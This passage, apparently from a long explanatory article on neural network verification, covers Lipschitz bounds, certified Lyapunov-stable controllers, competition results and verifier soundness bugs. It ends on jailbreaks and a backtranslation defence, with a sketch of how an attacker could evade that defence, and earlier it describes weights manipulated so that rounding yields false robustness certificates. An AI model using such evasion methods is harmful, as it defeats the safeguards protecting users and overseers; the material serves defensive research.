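where ‖·‖ here means the largest absolute value of any coordinate. If the margin h has constant L on a perturbation ball of radius ε around x₀, it cannot fall below h(x₀) − Lε anywhere in the ball. An upper bound on L can therefore prove robustness.

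The simplest upper bound multiplies together the norms of the weight matrices, which measure how much each layer can stretch a change. For the two-neuron network h(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) from the worked example, this gives 1 × 2 = 2, but the true constant is 1 because the graph of h is never steeper than 1. The chain rule gives a better bound. The slope of h is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Each is 0 or 1, so the slope of h lies between −1 and 1, and the constant is at most 1.

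Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extended this idea to large networks. The slopes of a network with many inputs and outputs form a matrix, the Jacobian. The chain rule computes it from the last layer to the first:

J_i = J_{i+1} Δ_i W_i.

Here W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, and Δ_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. At the kink of a ReLU, where the slope is undefined, the method allows the diagonal entry to take every value between 0 and 1. The norm of the Jacobian is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and the maximum of this norm over the region is the Lipschitz constant.

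This calculation is itself a computational graph. Shi and colleagues attach it to the graph of the original network, which determines the active neurons, and bound the norm by linear bound propagation. They need a relaxation for the product of an entry J and an uncertain slope s between 0 and 1. Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. RecurJac, an earlier method, bounds the product by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues use the lines

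0.5J − 0.75 ≤ sJ ≤ 0.5J + 0.75,

which are half as far apart. They proved that no valid linear bounds are tighter. Splitting an undecided neuron fixes its slope at 0 or 1 and tightens the result further.

On a very small network, an exact solver found a constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds, and the new method gave 12.28 in 7 seconds without splitting. On a wider version with 128 neurons per layer, the solver had only reached an upper bound of 457 after 1,000 seconds, while the new method reached 28.7 in about 60 seconds. The next table gives average upper bounds for larger networks, where splitting was used only on MNIST.

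| Data and network | Product of norms | RecurJac's relaxation | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The improvements are large, but a constant of a million is useless for proving robustness. With that constant, changing every input by 0.001 could move a score by 1,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks remain out of reach. They also did not use their bounds for training, whereas the Lipschitz-based methods obtain networks with small constants by training with such bounds.

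The signs of the slopes can also prove that an output never decreases as one input increases. In the two-neuron example, knowing that the slope lies between −1 and 1 is not enough, because it could be negative. After a split at x = 0, both ReLU slopes are 0 on the left, so h is flat there. On the right, s₁ is 1, so the slope of h lies between 0 and 1. Therefore, h never decreases.

Shi and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its whole range and held the others fixed. They proved that the predicted chance of a high income rises with weekly working hours for 98 people, with education for 58 and with age for 40. For capital gains, they could prove it for only 5. They took this to mean that the network had learned little monotonicity in that feature, but loose bounds could also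 produce a low figure.

### Controllers that provably settle

A neural network can also steer a machine. At each time step t, the controller u reads the state x_t, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action. The next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u(x_t)),

where f now stands for the equations of motion. The aim is to prove that the system settles at a target state x*, for instance with the pendulum upright. Simulations can test only some of the starting states, and only for a limited time.

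A Lyapunov function V makes a complete proof possible. It works like a measure of energy, with V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state. The decrease condition requires

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x_t)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, less than 1% remains after 50 steps, and the system approaches x* as V approaches zero. The verifier has to check only a single step, but the conclusion holds for all future time.

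The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to x*. To certify part of it, researchers choose a box B of states around x* and a threshold ρ, and define S as the states in B where V(x) < ρ. The decrease condition must hold throughout S, not just in a ball around one data point, because each step takes the system to a new state where the condition must hold again. If the verifier missed a small part of S, the system could enter it and stop converging.

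Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found an omission of this kind in an earlier team's verification program, which had skipped parts of the box for a model of a vertical take-off aircraft. After the program was corrected, that team's training method no longer worked on the aircraft model. Lujie Yang of MIT and Hongkai Dai of the Toyota Research Institute led the paper, and Shi is a co-author.

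Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in B, and then certified only the states below the lowest value of V on the edge of the box. Yang and colleagues instead prove that every state in B meets one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside S and the proof makes no promise about it; or
- V decreases as required and the next state is still in B.

In a simple example of theirs, each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, V is the squared distance from the target, and B is a square with sides of length 2. The old approach certifies a circle of area 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square, which has area 4.

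The controller and a Lyapunov function V are trained together. The formula for V makes it positive away from the target, whatever the weights are. An attack searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, training corrects the networks on those states, and the cycle repeats. After training, α,β-CROWN checks the conditions over the whole box of states by splitting the ranges of the state variables.

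The method also handles output feedback, in which the controller receives only sensor readings. A second network estimates the state from these readings, and the proof must also cover the errors in this estimate. Yang and colleagues gave the first formal proofs of this type for neural controllers. One is for a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle, and another is for a drone that flies in a vertical plane and has six lidar rays for sensing. The drone proof took 8.9 hours.

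### Training with the verifier's bounds

Training against an attack removes the violations the attack finds, but it does not make the networks easy to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CT-BaB, a certified training method that computes upper bounds on the violation with auto_LiRPA and trains the networks to lower them.

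A bound over the whole box would be far too loose, so CT-BaB starts with a grid of smaller boxes. After each epoch, it takes every box it cannot yet verify and splits it in two along the dimension that gives the lowest loss. For the drone with lidar, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million in two hours of training. By then, the bounds verified 94% of them, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest by splitting them further.

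The loss also includes a term that keeps S large. Without it, training could make V exceed ρ almost everywhere, and the property would then be true but cover almost no states.

The table compares the two methods, with region size given as the volume of S. "Dimensions" counts the state variables, including estimation errors.

| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues: time, region | CT-BaB: time, region |
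|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s, 6.26 | 5.3 s, 12.2 |
| Drone, full state | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.29 | 49 s, 54.4 |
| Drone, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h, 0.0000000067 | 0.8 h, 0.0000011 |

The CT-BaB verification times depend on starting α,β-CROWN from the boxes from training. Without them, α,β-CROWN still had no result for the lidar drone after 12 hours. The times also exclude training, which often took longer than with the older method, although Shi and colleagues report a lower total time for the lidar drone.

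The certified region for the lidar drone has 164 times the volume it had before, which in eight dimensions is equivalent to making it 1.9 times as wide in every direction. It still fills only about 0.1% of the box B, the same share as a box about 43% as wide in each dimension. For the pendulum in the first row, the certified region fills 88% of the box.

The largest system in either paper has eight dimensions. Shi and colleagues warn that verification may fail altogether for systems with many more, and suggest that splitting on the networks' internal neurons might help.

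All these proofs assume that f describes the machine's motion exactly and that time advances in fixed steps. For output feedback, they also assume an exact model of the sensor, and the only uncertainty they allow is in the initial conditions. They leave out wind, sensor noise and any error in the drone's assumed mass, each of which could make V rise at a state where it was proved to fall.

Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark with a CT-BaB controller, in which the α,β-CROWN team replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof about that system would apply to the original equations only if someone also bounded the approximation error and showed that the decrease condition still holds under that error.

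## Judging what a proof guarantees

A reported proof is only as good as the program that produced it and the property someone chose to prove. The main public evidence about the programs comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. It measures how many properties a verifier can settle within a time limit, but it is less good at detecting false proofs.

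### The competition record

The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or an answer of "unknown" scores nothing. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark (a set of related problems) gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

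α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Shi lists the first four wins as awards, and the certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) names Shi as one of nine team members. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, acknowledge Shi's work on the verifier that year but do not list Shi in the team. The 2026 entry has no such acknowledgement, though the verifier still uses GenBaB.

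The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for five of the 13 verifiers in the main track of the 2026 competition. The track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. The last column also counts counterexamples that a verifier claimed but did not supply.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
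| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines mostly known techniques, including α-CROWN's slope tuning and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Since an AI system can now turn published methods into a competitive verifier this quickly, a high score is weaker evidence of years of careful development than it used to be.

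Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that runs an attack and then computes auto_LiRPA's bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The stronger verifiers therefore differ from a simple one mainly in what they can prove, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

Preparation also affects the scores. Teams choose the settings for their own verifiers and can propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

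### False proofs

The organisers usually do not know in advance whether a property is true. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, so a false proof is not penalised if nobody finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of image Transformers. No participant could refute any of them, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

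SoundnessBench, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, was designed to catch such errors. Its 26 networks sort random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers into two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten inputs that would get a counterexample and ten that would not, so that developers could not assume every property was false. They put each counterexample near a corner of its perturbation ball by changing every coordinate by at least 98% of ε.

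To keep the planted errors hidden during training, Zhou and colleagues used two devices:

- The network had to prefer the wrong class by only 0.01, because a more confident error was easier for attacks to find.
- Each round of training reused attack points from up to 300 recent rounds, because correcting only the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were found neither by an attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps nor by a second collection of attacks. They lie in very small regions. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a counterexample to a correctly classified point was 0.00026 for ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 for ε = 0.2.

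Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, and so did NeuralSAT. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, on one network with a tanh activation and two image Transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, but neither could handle the Transformers.

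The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, which both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Average pooling slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and gave no warning when it didn't. If a window three pixels wide moves by one pixel, neighbouring windows overlap, and bounds computed without the overlap apply to a different network. The library's developers used the SoundnessBench test cases to help fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

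Xu and colleagues' soundness proof for auto_LiRPA is correct, but it assumes that the rule for each operation is valid, and the program contained an invalid rule. The case also shows that comparing verifiers with one another, a common check, can miss errors, because two programs that share a library can agree by sharing its mistakes.

No verifier produced a false proof on the benchmark's simpler networks, which had only convolutional or fully connected layers and ReLUs. That is encouraging, but tests like these can miss bugs, just as attacks can miss counterexamples. The 2026 competition included a 60-problem version of SoundnessBench supplied by the α,β-CROWN team, so it was not really a blind test of α,β-CROWN.

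Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 properties that are true by construction. Some rely on the fact that

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)

is never negative when b is larger than c. A verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately can miss this. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 properties, the most of the five verifiers tested.

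Troxell and colleagues also tested a popular verifier, which they do not name, on properties they knew to be false, and found another bug that produced false proofs. A classifier fails if any wrong class can win, so a verifier may have to check several possibilities. In one of its modes, this verifier returned the result for the last possibility it checked, even if it had already found a counterexample for an earlier one. The developers have fixed this bug as well.

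### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to one million and then subtracting one million gives 0.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that rounding in the network's floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a certificate even if the certifier has no bugs and does no rounding itself. Murray tested a certifier based on Lipschitz constants on three ordinarily trained image classifiers and found counterexamples to its certificates, but only for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the test images found none at the radii researchers normally use.

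An attacker who controls the network's weights can do much more. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz constant the same, but they make the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic about a million times larger. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 370 false certificates for a CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of those issued. A customer who receives a network and a certificate from an untrusted supplier therefore has reason to worry about rounding.

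Murray's own certifier also bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and requires the margin to cover this as well. Among the competition entries, PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The description of α,β-CROWN, which uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, includes no such statement.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to score. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as incorrect rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. α,β-CROWN had none in either set.

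For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the stated region, and they computed the network's output in a fixed software environment. If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any rival verifier's proof. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the rival's proof is not refuted. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the output the organisers compute is also rounded.

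A more thorough remedy is for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them. For the two-neuron worked example, the proof could consist of the cut at x = 0 and the linear bound on each half. The checker would confirm that the halves cover the region and that both bounds are valid and positive, without relying on the search that found them. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually. The checker would still need to be correct and account for rounding.

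### What the property covers

In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, Zhang describes verification as a way to "formally guarantee that an AI system will produce the correct outputs". This requires a mathematical definition of "correct". For an image classifier, "correct" usually means robust within a perturbation ball. A proof for the ball around one image does not cover a rotated copy, a photograph from a new camera or an object the network has never seen.

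Better properties are possible when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so a property can cover a range of flight situations. The Lyapunov conditions for controllers also cover a range of physical states.

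Language is a harder case. The competition's safeNLP benchmark includes a classifier meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its creators rephrase a question in many ways, use a separate language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and draw a box around the results. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters (adjustable coefficients), but not the language model that produces its inputs. A new phrasing of the question may also fall outside the box.

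The Transformers that verifiers can handle are also tiny. The two in the competition's image benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many. Murray notes that researchers have applied Lipschitz-based certification to networks with billions of parameters, so size is not an absolute barrier. But those certificates also concern small changes to an input, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

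### The debate about guarantees for AI safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of proofs. They argue that AI systems in high-stakes settings need quantitative safety guarantees, which tests alone cannot provide. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

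In the small-scale controller proofs by Yang, Shi and their colleagues, the equations of motion are the world model, the Lyapunov conditions are the specification, and α,β-CROWN is the verifier.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this plan fails at the world model. A proof about the physical world needs complete rules and accurate data on starting conditions. Dickson expects neither to be available for the most concerning threats, which may involve biology or human society. At best, a proof would then apply to a rough approximation of the world over a short time. The drone proofs already have this weakness, because their equations leave out wind and sensor noise.

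Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, defended it in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The original proposal allows a guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm and a world model to cover a range of possibilities instead of making one prediction, so it does not require certainty about the world. This answers part of Dickson's objection, but someone must still show that the range is wide enough. Engineers can measure the winds a drone is likely to meet, but they have no comparable way to measure everything people might do with a language model's answers.

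AI systems are making proofs easier to produce. Murray used AI to develop computer-checked proofs, and AI produced most of Vibecheck. This strengthens the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, but it does little to show that a world model is accurate.

### Shi's work on language models

For large language models, Shi has relied on testing, and lists two such papers from 2024 in *Publications*. One of them, *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, found that detectors of AI-written text become much less reliable when someone tries to evade them.

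The other, *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, is by Yihan Wang and Shi, who contributed equally, with Andrew Bai and Hsieh. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it will answer. Someone might, for instance, hide a request for a phishing email inside a long piece of fiction. The defence works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer to the original prompt, but the user does not see it yet.
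2. A language model reads only the answer and guesses what prompt could have led to it. In the example, the guess might be "Write a phishing email".
3. The original model receives the guessed prompt. If it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer.

The attacker writes the original prompt but does not directly control the guessed one, so the guessed prompt tends to reveal the real request. The method needs no further training because it uses the model's existing ability to refuse plainly stated harmful requests. In the experiments, it blocked more attacks than earlier defences in the cases that were hard for them, and it had little effect on the quality of answers to harmless prompts.

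These results cover the attacks the researchers tried. The defence fails if the guessed prompt sounds harmless, or if the model would have answered the plain request anyway. An attacker who knows how the defence works can look for harmful answers that lead to harmless-sounding guesses, and the paper gives no bound on how often such a search would succeed.
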